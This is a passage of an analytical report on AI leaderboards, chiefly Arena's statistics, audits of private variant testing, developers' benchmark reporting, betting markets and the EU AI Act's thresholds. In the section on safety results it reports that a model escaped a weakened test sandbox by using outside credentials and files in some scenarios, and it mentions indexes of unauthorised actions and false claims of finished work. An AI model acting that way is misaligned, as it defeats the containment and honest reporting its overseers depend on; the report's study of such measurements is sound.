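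As one defence, Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. This reduced the largest gain from interference with the list of models from 15 places to 8, though the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Arena could also refuse to list many similar models at once. To counter interference with prompts, they suggest grouping prompts and weighting the groups equally, so that a flood of one kind of question has less effect. Verified accounts would make it harder for one person to vote many times, and Arena could look for voters whose choices always help the same model.

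### The mix of prompts

A ranking can also change unintentionally when users ask different questions, even if the models stay the same. Suppose model A wins 60% of coding comparisons against model B but only 45% of the rest. A comes out ahead overall if coding makes up more than a third of the prompts, and B does if it makes up less.

More votes do not solve this problem. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that more data reduce uncertainty about a model's average performance but not the variation between tasks. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and university subjects, they could separate 15 models into clear groups on high-school macroeconomics but could not reliably tell any of them apart on abstract algebra. They did not repeat this analysis for Arena's prompt categories because a single prompt often belongs to several categories.

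Huang and colleagues note that popular topics on Arena have included poetry and film recommendations. Opinions about a poem vary, so votes on such prompts may do little to separate the best models. But people ask chatbots for poems, so a ranking for everyday chat would serve its purpose less well if it left them out.

### Length and style

Users may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out, even when its content is no better. Arena's style adjustment adds terms for such features to the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates both the models' strengths and how much each feature helps an answer win, so the adjusted scores compare models as if their answers were alike in style.

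For example, if model A wins 55% of its votes against model B, it leads by 35 points. If A's answers are longer, and length alone raises its odds of winning by 10%, adjusting for length lowers its win rate to 52.6% and its lead to 18 points. Near the top of the table, an adjustment of that size could move a model by several places.

The effect of style may differ between groups of users and between types of answer. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller arena that fits its ratings in the same way as Arena. Its developers estimated the style effects from the votes it collected, separately for each of two stages, instead of using the values that Arena published in 2024. Like Arena, they excluded comparisons involving web search from these ratings, because answers with search results and citations differ in style from ordinary chat.

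Adjusting scores for style is useful for finding out which model has better content, but it can remove real differences in quality. An answer may be longer because it covers a case that a shorter one missed, and a clear layout helps the reader. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use will get its style along with its content, so the unadjusted score may be the better guide for them.

### The case for Arena

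Arena gets a constant supply of new questions from people using chatbots. In *SWE-Duel*, Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain that the tasks in a fixed public benchmark, by contrast, eventually leak into models' training data. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce its reference solutions. Minn and colleagues add that voters' preferences are noisy and differ from correctness, so a ranking based on votes avoids the leaks but cannot replace a test with right answers.

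Arena is also unusually easy to check, because its operators have released votes and publish its margins and rank spreads. The researchers who found its rankings fragile mostly used those votes. An independent recalculation confirmed the rank spread for every model in the top ten.

Arena also reliably separates strong models from weak ones. In the 140,000-vote dataset, none of the models ranked ninth or lower had an interval that reached the top eight, and none of the bottom five could have placed higher than 41st. A buyer can therefore be fairly sure that users prefer the fifth-place model to the fortieth, but a lead of one or two places doesn't justify paying much more. In September, Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much per word processed as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two points behind it.

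## Audits of developers and of Arena

Arena's published votes leave out battles with unreleased private variants, so they don't show how many versions of a model a developer tried before listing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number by asking each model who had made it.

From January to March 2025, the researchers' script opened about 150 battles a day on the site, 5,864 in all, and entered questions such as "Who are you?" When a code-named model repeatedly answered that it was Llama, trained by Meta, the researchers attributed it to Meta. The audit should have had almost no effect on the rankings, because the script voted only for ties and Arena discards votes on battles in which a model reveals its identity.

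They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

These counts are approximate. One of Meta's 27 variants identified itself only once, and 14 other variants never gave a usable answer. Models can also misidentify themselves. Several variants said they were ChatGPT, though their code names showed that they belonged to Arena's own research. Because the three months led up to a Meta launch, a different company might have had the highest count in another quarter. But LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* lists six claims that the operators consider false, and the count of 27 is not among them. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than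 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

Several of the auditors had a stake in the result because they work at Cohere, which builds models and lists them on Arena. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), the software developer Simon Willison quotes their account of how the audit began. The auditors noticed that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones, asked the organisers about it in November 2024, and learned in the discussions that some companies were testing several variants at once.

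Singh and colleagues describe this as an undisclosed practice that benefited a handful of companies. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since 1 March 2024. The policy that LMSYS (2024) published then does say that developers can test unreleased models anonymously until the score settles or the developer withdraws the model. It is less clear that every developer knew it could test dozens of models at once, because LMArena promised in the same reply to say so explicitly in future. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now includes that statement.

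LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that since January 2025 it had run nine pre-release tests for Cohere, two or three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That comparison leaves out Meta, and at least four of Cohere's tests were the auditors' own experiments. Cohere had never tested a private variant before those experiments, and an open policy does little for developers who don't know about it.

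### What a developer gains by testing many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates in its summary of findings that a developer gains about 100 points by testing ten variants and publishing the best. In a simulation described in the main text, testing 20 variants adds about 50 points. LMArena objected that the paper's original chart had nothing to do with Arena, since it showed only the highest of several random draws from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, adds that the chart confused luck with real differences between variants. It also argues that helping developers find a better version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

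The arithmetic of the winner's curse can separate the two. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If all the variants are equally good, that error is the only thing that separates them, and the whole gain from choosing the best is luck. The researchers also consider variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. In that case luck accounts for only 6.3² / (20² + 6.3²), or about 9%, of the gain:

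| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally good (all luck) | Gain if true scores vary by 20 points | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

The two sides hardly disagree about the effect of luck alone. For 50 identical variants, a formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 18 points, and LMArena's simulation gave about 11. They disagree about how much variants really differ. Ten variants would add 100 points only if their true scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is a large spread for versions of one model, given that the whole top ten spanned 89 points in mid-2025.

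Most of a large gain would therefore be real, in that voters would keep preferring the chosen variant. Its users benefit if they share the voters' preferences. But the rank still partly reflects how much each developer tested, because a rival that tests only one version has to guess which of its candidates voters would prefer. Singh and colleagues simulate a case in which a developer with a weaker set of models overtakes a stronger one by testing more variants.

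They also tried private testing on the live site. In March 2025 they entered the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, under two code names without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, and chance can indeed produce a 17-point gap when each margin is about 20 points. But a developer allowed to keep the higher-scoring copy can still gain four places. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. That gap is just outside its margin of error, so some of it is probably real.

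LMArena also answered that luck affects a score less as new users vote. If a chosen variant's score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, and Arena keeps those votes in the count, the error falls to about 1.4 points by 27,189 votes, the number Claude Fable 5 had in September 2026. That is small, but Claude Fable 5 led by only two points. The error is largest at launch, when the score gets the most attention. Until 2025, Arena would announce a privately tested model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so a launch score could be based entirely on the votes used to choose the variant.

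Willison thought Arena's first replies missed the point. Arena's operators had stressed that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. He answered that this rule is what lets a company try dozens of versions and show only the best one. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model with the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores.

### Llama 4 Maverick

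In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4, and an entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on Arena. Meta released a different Maverick model to the public. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena's operators that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, said they would add the released version to the site and rank it separately, and promised to change their rules.

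When a developer releases its best-scoring variant, users get the model they voted for. In this case, the score came from an experimental version but was used to publicize a different model. The votes may have been accurate for the experimental version, so the mistake could be corrected only by noticing that the two models were different, not by collecting more votes.

The case shows that a leading company built a version of its model to suit voters and entered that version instead of its product. The audit of private variants could not show this for any other company, because the researchers never saw how the code-named models differed. The case does not prove that Meta set out to deceive, since the model's name included "Experimental" all along and Arena's statement describes a disagreement over what its policy meant.

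### Who receives the prompts

Each battle also sends a real user's question to two developers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

LMArena disputed an even lower figure, 8.8% for open-source models, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% excludes open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which have more restrictive licences. Including them raises the share to 38.5%, close to LMArena's number. But Llama and Gemma come from two of the largest companies in the field, so the share for open models overstates what small developers receive.

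The imbalance arises partly because large companies list more models and partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, one model from OpenAI and one from Google each appeared in 34% of the battles that the script sampled, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Those peaks come from only 100 to 152 battles a day, and picking each company's highest day exaggerates them, just as picking the best variant exaggerates a score, but chance cannot explain a tenfold difference. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. OpenAI's peak came on 28 February 2025 with the new GPT-4.5, but Google's came from a private variant called "enigma".

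Running more private variants also brings in more prompts. When the auditors ran three variants instead of one, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, though Arena's public list named only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear this way, at 88% or 89% compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

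Recent prompts are useful to developers because some of them recur. Of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see what a developer could do with such data, Singh and colleagues trained a small model in three ways, with the same amount of training each time. An AI model then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. They also used the MMLU benchmark to check general knowledge.

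| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study's best-known result, a 112% gain, is a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model that already won half its comparisons could not gain 112%, because its win rate would exceed 100%, so the figure doesn't apply to the leading models.

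LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so its results are not evidence about Arena itself. Singh and colleagues note that those results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings, but that correlation describes ordinary models and might weaken for one trained to do well on such prompts. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that Arena data made the model much better at answering Arena's kind of question and no better at MMLU. Some of that improvement would please users, since the questions came from real people, but the higher score did not reflect a general rise in ability.

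### Arena's rules since the audit

Arena kept some of the promises in its reply and changed others. It had said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a different rule from 18 September 2025: any model tested anonymously before its release now carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes. This rule applies regardless of the number of variants, but it is vaguer about how many votes are needed. The same month, Arena began to remove votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

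Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the rules as of 30 April 2026, which can be compared with what the auditors asked for:

| Recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep every tested variant's score on the public table | Arena gives the developer the results privately and then removes the variant |
| Set a fixed limit on variants per developer | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
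| Set clear criteria for retiring models | The criteria are still loose, but a public list names all retired models |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| Disclose all tested models and how often they appear | The rules require no such disclosure for private variants |

Under Arena's rules, once testing of a public model starts, the developer can't stop it and Arena will publish the score. But a developer can withdraw a private variant at any time, and the public never learns how it did. So developers can still choose the best of many variants, and the written rules now allow every developer to do this.

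Arena has done more about the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score at launch, before its model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer has two weeks to release the model, and Arena removes the entry if the two versions differ. An undated version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires the release to be worldwide. Arena still relies on developers to tell the truth, but a developer would find it harder to excuse a false written statement than a misreading of the policy.

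Arena also reweights battles when it calculates scores, so that showing a model more often does not raise its score. This does not give developers equal access to prompts, however, and Arena openly states in its rules that it shares conversations from private tests to help developers improve their models.

There is a good case for private testing. In an introduction to the site, LMArena argued that the more unreleased models its users try, the more influence they have on what companies release. Developers would compare versions anyway, and Arena says it lets the public take part in a choice that companies would otherwise make privately. Publishing the number of variants tested would keep that benefit and let readers discount a score that came from 27 attempts.

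### Who pays for Arena

Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. When the team formed a company, LMArena wrote that it had not fully worked out how to make money but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. In September 2025 it began selling *AI Evaluations*, a service that offers detailed analyses based on users' votes, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. Its customers include developers whose models Arena ranks.

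Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports that annualised revenue passed $100 million within eight months. Annualised revenue scales a recent period up to a full year, so this is roughly $8.3 million a month. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that the figure had more than tripled since December. She adds that customers pay for what they use, so the income is not recurring. If a few large developers ran fewer evaluations, Arena's revenue would fall quickly.

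LMArena promises to rank all public models by the same method regardless of its commercial interests, keep the leaderboard free, and offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open models. The Leaderboard Illusion cannot show whether LMArena has kept these promises, because the paper's data end in April 2025, before the paid service existed. The paper criticises Arena's policies but does not accuse it of changing votes.

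A customer that buys an evaluation to decide which model to release wants it to be accurate, because a flattering report could lead it to release the worse version. It has less reason to want the public table to be accurate. Arena could favour a customer there without changing any votes, for instance by giving it more test slots or quicker results. Arena also sells samples of user feedback, and the auditors' training experiment suggests that such data can raise a model's score on Arena-style questions. If customers value the privacy of their failed variants, Arena would lose business under a rule that required it to publish those variants' scores. The World Bank faced a similar problem when it ranked countries that were also its shareholders.

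The money pays for something of public value, though. Every battle requires answers from two models, which cost money to run. Users get free access to the newest systems, and researchers get vote data that most benchmark companies would keep to themselves. When it became a company, LMArena said it would improve the site's security and support more open research, which a student project would have struggled to afford. Charging readers would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also reduce the number of voters on whom the scores depend. A less drastic safeguard would be to publish which ranked developers are customers and how many private tests each has run. Outsiders could then check whether paying customers get more tests, or rise faster, than comparable developers that don't pay.

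### How much effort goes into rank

Developers have a clear incentive to test many variants and to train on Arena-style data, and at least one built a model to appeal to voters. This matches the contest model's assumption that companies will invest in whatever wins votes. It is much harder to tell how much of their work this accounts for.

The 27 variants may have cost Meta little. Singh and colleagues explain that developers usually finish with several candidates that differ only in the last stages of training. Choosing among them by Arena votes is cheap compared with building the model, and the candidates would probably exist without Arena. A company could also spend months tuning a model for voters and test only one variant. The number of variants measures how much a company uses the site, but it is a poor guide to how much money or staff time the company devotes to its rank.

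The auditors also point to the timing of releases. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took first place the next day. The auditors argue that nobody develops a new model in a week, so Google must have been testing several versions in parallel. That is plausible, but companies keep several versions in development for many reasons, and the dates don't show whether Google changed anything to regain first place.

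Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as the share of computing time or staff they devote to voters' preferences compared with reliability or safety testing. Outsiders can look for indirect signs in Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, which ranks models by failures during real tasks, including unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished work. If rank drives development, these failures should now decline faster than similar ones that no leaderboard tracks.

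## What model announcements and news reports select

Developers choose which test results to put in a launch announcement, and journalists choose which results from developers and leaderboards to report. Anyone who follows AI through the news sees only the results that remain.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when they released 139 models in 2025. It covers press releases and company blogs, which address the general public, but not technical documents. The researchers selected the developers partly by their rankings on Arena.

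Of the 139 releases, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they named 231 different ones. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

Those percentages make the field look more scattered than it is, because a benchmark that one company mentioned once counts as much as a favourite. The most common, AIME 2025, which consists of problems from an American mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8% of announcements. But comparison requires the same test in both announcements. For two announcements picked at random, the chance that both include a given benchmark is roughly the square of its share:

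| Benchmark | Share of announcements | Chance that two random announcements both include it |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (most often mentioned) | 46.8% | 22% |
| MMMLU (tenth) | 24.5% | 6% |
| HMMT 2025 (fifteenth) | 16.0% | 3% |

Two announcements may share some other test, so the chance of finding any common score is higher than this. Someone who cares about one particular skill will still often find no common score for it.

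Developers also disagree about what a shared test measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have put it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers seem to keep using a popular test after its errors become known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam that Baack and colleagues found came after that report, though the benchmark was only months old and its use would probably have grown anyway. Chemistry and biology make up about 18% of the exam, so the errors affect roughly one question in twenty.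 That could reorder models with close scores but would not change the broad ranking.

Some developers test their models on benchmarks they created, alone or with others. Baack and colleagues counted 36 such benchmarks, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. New abilities do need new tests, and all 12 benchmarks of strategic planning in the collection date from 2025. But a company that designs a test can choose one that suits its model.

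A similar doubt arises when a company pays for a test. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, kept the partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them. The evidence against Meta is more direct. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, the mismatch between the Maverick model on Arena and the one Meta released was not an isolated case.

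### Where the safety results are

According to Baack and colleagues, none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, potential harms or safety. This finding depends partly on definitions. Two of the benchmarks test answers to health questions, and the eighth most popular, SimpleQA, tests whether a model gets facts right, which other researchers count as part of responsible AI. But no announcement reported a benchmark of, for example, resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads.

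The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, compares seven prominent models on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks, one of which is SimpleQA. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results, but only 5 of the 63 possible safety and responsible AI results. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two of those five.

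Developers run internal safety tests and hire people to attack their models, so Stanford HAI does not conclude that they ignore safety. But they rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks. Common benchmarks are sometimes hard to choose, because a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. Gaps in reporting are harder to excuse for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which apply to most models in much the same way.

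Developers report most of their safety tests in system cards, long documents published alongside a model. Baack and colleagues deliberately excluded these documents, so their zero describes only what companies advertise. System cards contain absolute results such as failure rates, but developers often present them beside results for their own earlier models. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security (November 2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

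The failure rate was more than 90% lower than Mythos 5's but hardly different from Opus 5.5's, so the size of the improvement depends on the comparison chosen. Neither comparison shows whether one failure in about 32 scenarios is acceptable. This rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox and the model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. The rate also doesn't show whether Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, whose system cards report different tests.

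Announcements have begun to include safety results too. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reported the model's 0% failure rate on unauthorised actions, again comparing it with an older OpenAI model. OpenAI may have published the number more because of embarrassment over the Hugging Face break-in than because of competition.

Independent leaderboards also focus on capabilities. Stanford HAI notes that Arena, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis shape how people see models, but that most of their tests cover reasoning, coding, mathematics and images. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests behind the company's index, which cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge. One penalises wrong answers but not refusals to answer, which rewards a model for admitting ignorance. None is a dedicated test of whether a model would help with an attack, so a developer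 could remove a model's safeguards against misuse without lowering its rank.

Adding safety tests to the index might not help much. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies for the European Commission's research centre. One finding they report is that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a company could pass off a more capable model as a safer one. Arena's Alignment Index may have the same problem.

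### Scarcity as a reason to look at ranks

The lack of comparable scores could explain why leaderboards are popular, regardless of how much attention buyers have. Suppose a buyer is choosing between new models from two companies whose announcements have no test in common. Arena puts both models through the same procedure, so even a buyer with unlimited time would look there.

Comparable scores are less scarce for the best-known models. Stanford HAI considers the capability tests these models share good enough to make comparison straightforward. This is compatible with the findings of Baack and colleagues, who count every benchmark and not only the famous ones. They find that developers share a core of well-known tests and add others that nobody else uses. But the shared tests become less useful over time. Artificial Analysis has since dropped GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark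 of 2025, from its index. Comparable scores are scarcest for safety, where readers also have few tables to consult.

The scarcity of comparisons from developers helps explain why people consult a leaderboard, but it doesn't explain as well why they would take only the order from it. Arena prints a score, a margin of error and a rank interval beside each model's position, and readers who came for a comparison that developers hadn't provided would have good reason to use those too. How journalists handle Arena's tables is therefore a better test of the claim about attention.

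### Ranks in the news

Arena calls itself "The Official AI Ranking" on its home page, and some reporters treat its tables as league standings. In *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King*, Elmarhar (2026) reported in the Moroccan newspaper *La Nouvelle Tribune* that Anthropic held the top five places and Meta the sixth and seventh. The short article describes models climbing, leading and overtaking in a "race", but it gives no scores or margins, although Arena publishes both.

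The weekly reports by IT之家 are far more careful. They include scores, margins of error and vote counts, along with a regular warning that small gaps count as ties. The report of 7 September 2026 still numbers the models from one to ten, although the leader, Claude Fable 5, was only 8 points ahead of the model in fifth place. The leader's gap to each of the next four models is within the combined margins of error of the two scores, so by the site's own rule all five tied for first place.

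The same table uses arrows to show how far each model has moved since the previous week. Six of the top ten had dropped one or two places because two new models had entered, in third and eighth place, and each model fell one place for every newcomer above it. The models already in the top ten had kept the same order, but someone skimming the arrows would see six of them in decline.

It is reasonable for IT之家 to list models in some order, and it gives readers the information they need to discount that order. It could also number the first five models "1" and leave out arrows that reflect only the addition of new models.

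Two articles from different countries are too few to establish what the press does in general. Branford and Kraft argue that journalists who cover AI progress help to perpetuate leaderboards and benchmark scores by drawing on them, while the winning laboratories gain praise, downloads, citations and trust. Their example is a 2023 *Forbes* article about GPT-4 beating 90% of lawyers on the bar exam, which compares the model with people rather than with rival models. This suggests that reporters will use an absolute measure when it is as easy to grasp as a rank, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts.

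Broader studies of AI coverage have mostly looked for hype. Baack and colleagues summarise two. Nielsen found that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take their claims at face value. Magalhães and Smit found less one-sided coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, which treated AI's impact as inevitable but its course as open to dispute. Reliance on industry sources would pass the developers' selection of results on to readers, but neither study shows whether reporters prefer ranks to levels. A researcher could test that by sampling articles about model launches and recording whether each gave a rank, a score or a result against a fixed standard. The count would have to allow for which results the developer had published, since reporters can't quote unreleased ones.

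Critics of election coverage complain about "horse-race" journalism, which concentrates on who is ahead in the polls at the expense of what the candidates would do. AI news can resemble this coverage, but its readers have less reason than voters to care about a narrow lead, because an election has one winner, whereas several AI models can be good enough at once and nobody has to use the leading one.

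### Betting on first place

Some people do stand to win or lose money on a narrow lead. Polymarket, a site where users bet on future events, offers a contract on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. According to the rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the company in first place on Arena wins. If two companies have exactly the same score, the one whose name comes first in the alphabet wins. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* shows that bettors traded $2.4 million on the equivalent contract for December 2025. In late September, Humphries (2026), in *Best AI Model Odds*, guided readers of a gambling site through such markets.

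商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a contract on the rival site Kalshi that relies on LiveBench instead of Arena. It pays out on the company that leads the coding average of LiveBench, a benchmark whose operators regularly rewrite its questions. In late August, Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, about two ahead of OpenAI's best model, and bettors put Anthropic's chance of finishing first at nearly 60%. A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. Bettors and forecasters had access to the same scores but disagreed widely about which company would lead four months later.

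A betting contract needs a public result that nobody can dispute, and a rank provides one. But a bet on whether any model will pass a fixed score would be just as easy to settle, so this need alone does not explain why contracts are based on which model ranks first.

Such odds are misleading only if readers forget what is being forecast. On 13 October 2026 商傳媒 reported that Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having October's best AI model, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. The article presented these odds as the market's judgement of each company's strength in AI. If the October contract followed the same rules as the year-end one, the odds only forecast which company would lead Arena's table at the end of the month. Despite its low odds, OpenAI had one of the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra, in Epoch AI's test of real work that October.

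## Relative measures in laws, government reports and safety policies

Like a betting contract, a law that puts duties on only some AI developers needs a result that nobody can dispute. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its class for the most powerful models. Companies that offer these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Legislators postponed many of the Act's other deadlines in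 2026 but, according to Mondaq, kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

### How the AI Act picks out the most advanced models

A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. *Recital 111*, part of the preamble that explains the law's reasoning, repeats this definition. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission does not read the definition as "a fixed level of capabilities" and expects the threshold to change as capabilities increase.

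The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit in November 2023, describes frontier AI in nearly the same words, as models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". Read literally, "today" is the day of the summit, which would fix the level at about that of GPT-4, but if the date moves, the definition is the same as the AI Act's. Nobody has had to settle which reading is correct because the declaration carries no penalties.

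A moving definition is flawed because a model can become less advanced than its rivals without becoming less dangerous. For example, if a model released in 2026 can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it can still do so just as well in 2028, even if ten better models exist by then.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the Act's numerical threshold, and can argue at the same time that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission then uses benchmark results and other evidence to judge whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so two equally capable models notified two years apart could get different decisions.

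To prevent abuse, the company has to supply the evidence, can't avoid classification by pointing to protections it has built, and must notify again if the facts change substantially. The European Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative, after considering factors such as how many people use it, how autonomously it works and what tools it can access. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this route is for models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced, so it also depends on a comparison with other models.

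### The fixed number beside the moving definition

The Act also contains an absolute test, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computer chips perform. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls this measure an imperfect proxy for risk but argues that it is the best first filter available, because regulators can count operations, learn the number early and have outsiders check it.

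The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of capability. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 3 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 three years later, about a ninth of the threshold. A model as capable as one that exceeded the Act's threshold in 2023 could then go unnoticed.

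Meanwhile companies are spending more on training, so more models are crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritized reviewing the threshold that year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission could use those criteria to say more about which abilities are dangerous.

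Reviewers would have to lower the threshold to keep the same abilities in the class as methods improve, but raise it to keep the class small enough for a limited staff to supervise. The EU has not decided which of these goals the threshold is meant to serve.

### Was an absolute scale available?

Lawmakers chose a comparison partly because nobody had agreed on an absolute scale. The recital itself concedes that people may understand a model's full range of abilities only after its release. Benchmarks offered no lasting scale either. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how tests wear out, with a formula for how much a single question helps to tell leading models apart:

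usefulness = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked into training or become a target for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty and capability are equal. For example, if φ(x) = e^(−x²), a question of difficulty 3 that has not leaked has a usefulness of 1 when the leading models are at 3, but only 0.02 once they reach 5. Writing new questions at the leading models' level requires experts, who are scarce, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise at an increasing rate.

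The problem is much worse for ranks than for thresholds, though. The question no longer separated the leaders, but a regulator could keep using it for years to check whether a new model had reached level 3, provided that the answer had not leaked. Lawmakers in 2023 lacked an agreement about which level was dangerous, and harder questions would not have produced one.

There is also a case for rules that compare models with the current leaders, because they direct scrutiny to the newest models, whose dangers people have had the least time to study. Some dangers of older models also shrink as defences catch up. Fraudulent emails written by a 2023 model, for example, are a smaller threat once banks and mail filters have adapted. The argument is weaker for abilities to which society adapts slowly, such as help with biological weapons.

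### Letting a reference model set the bar

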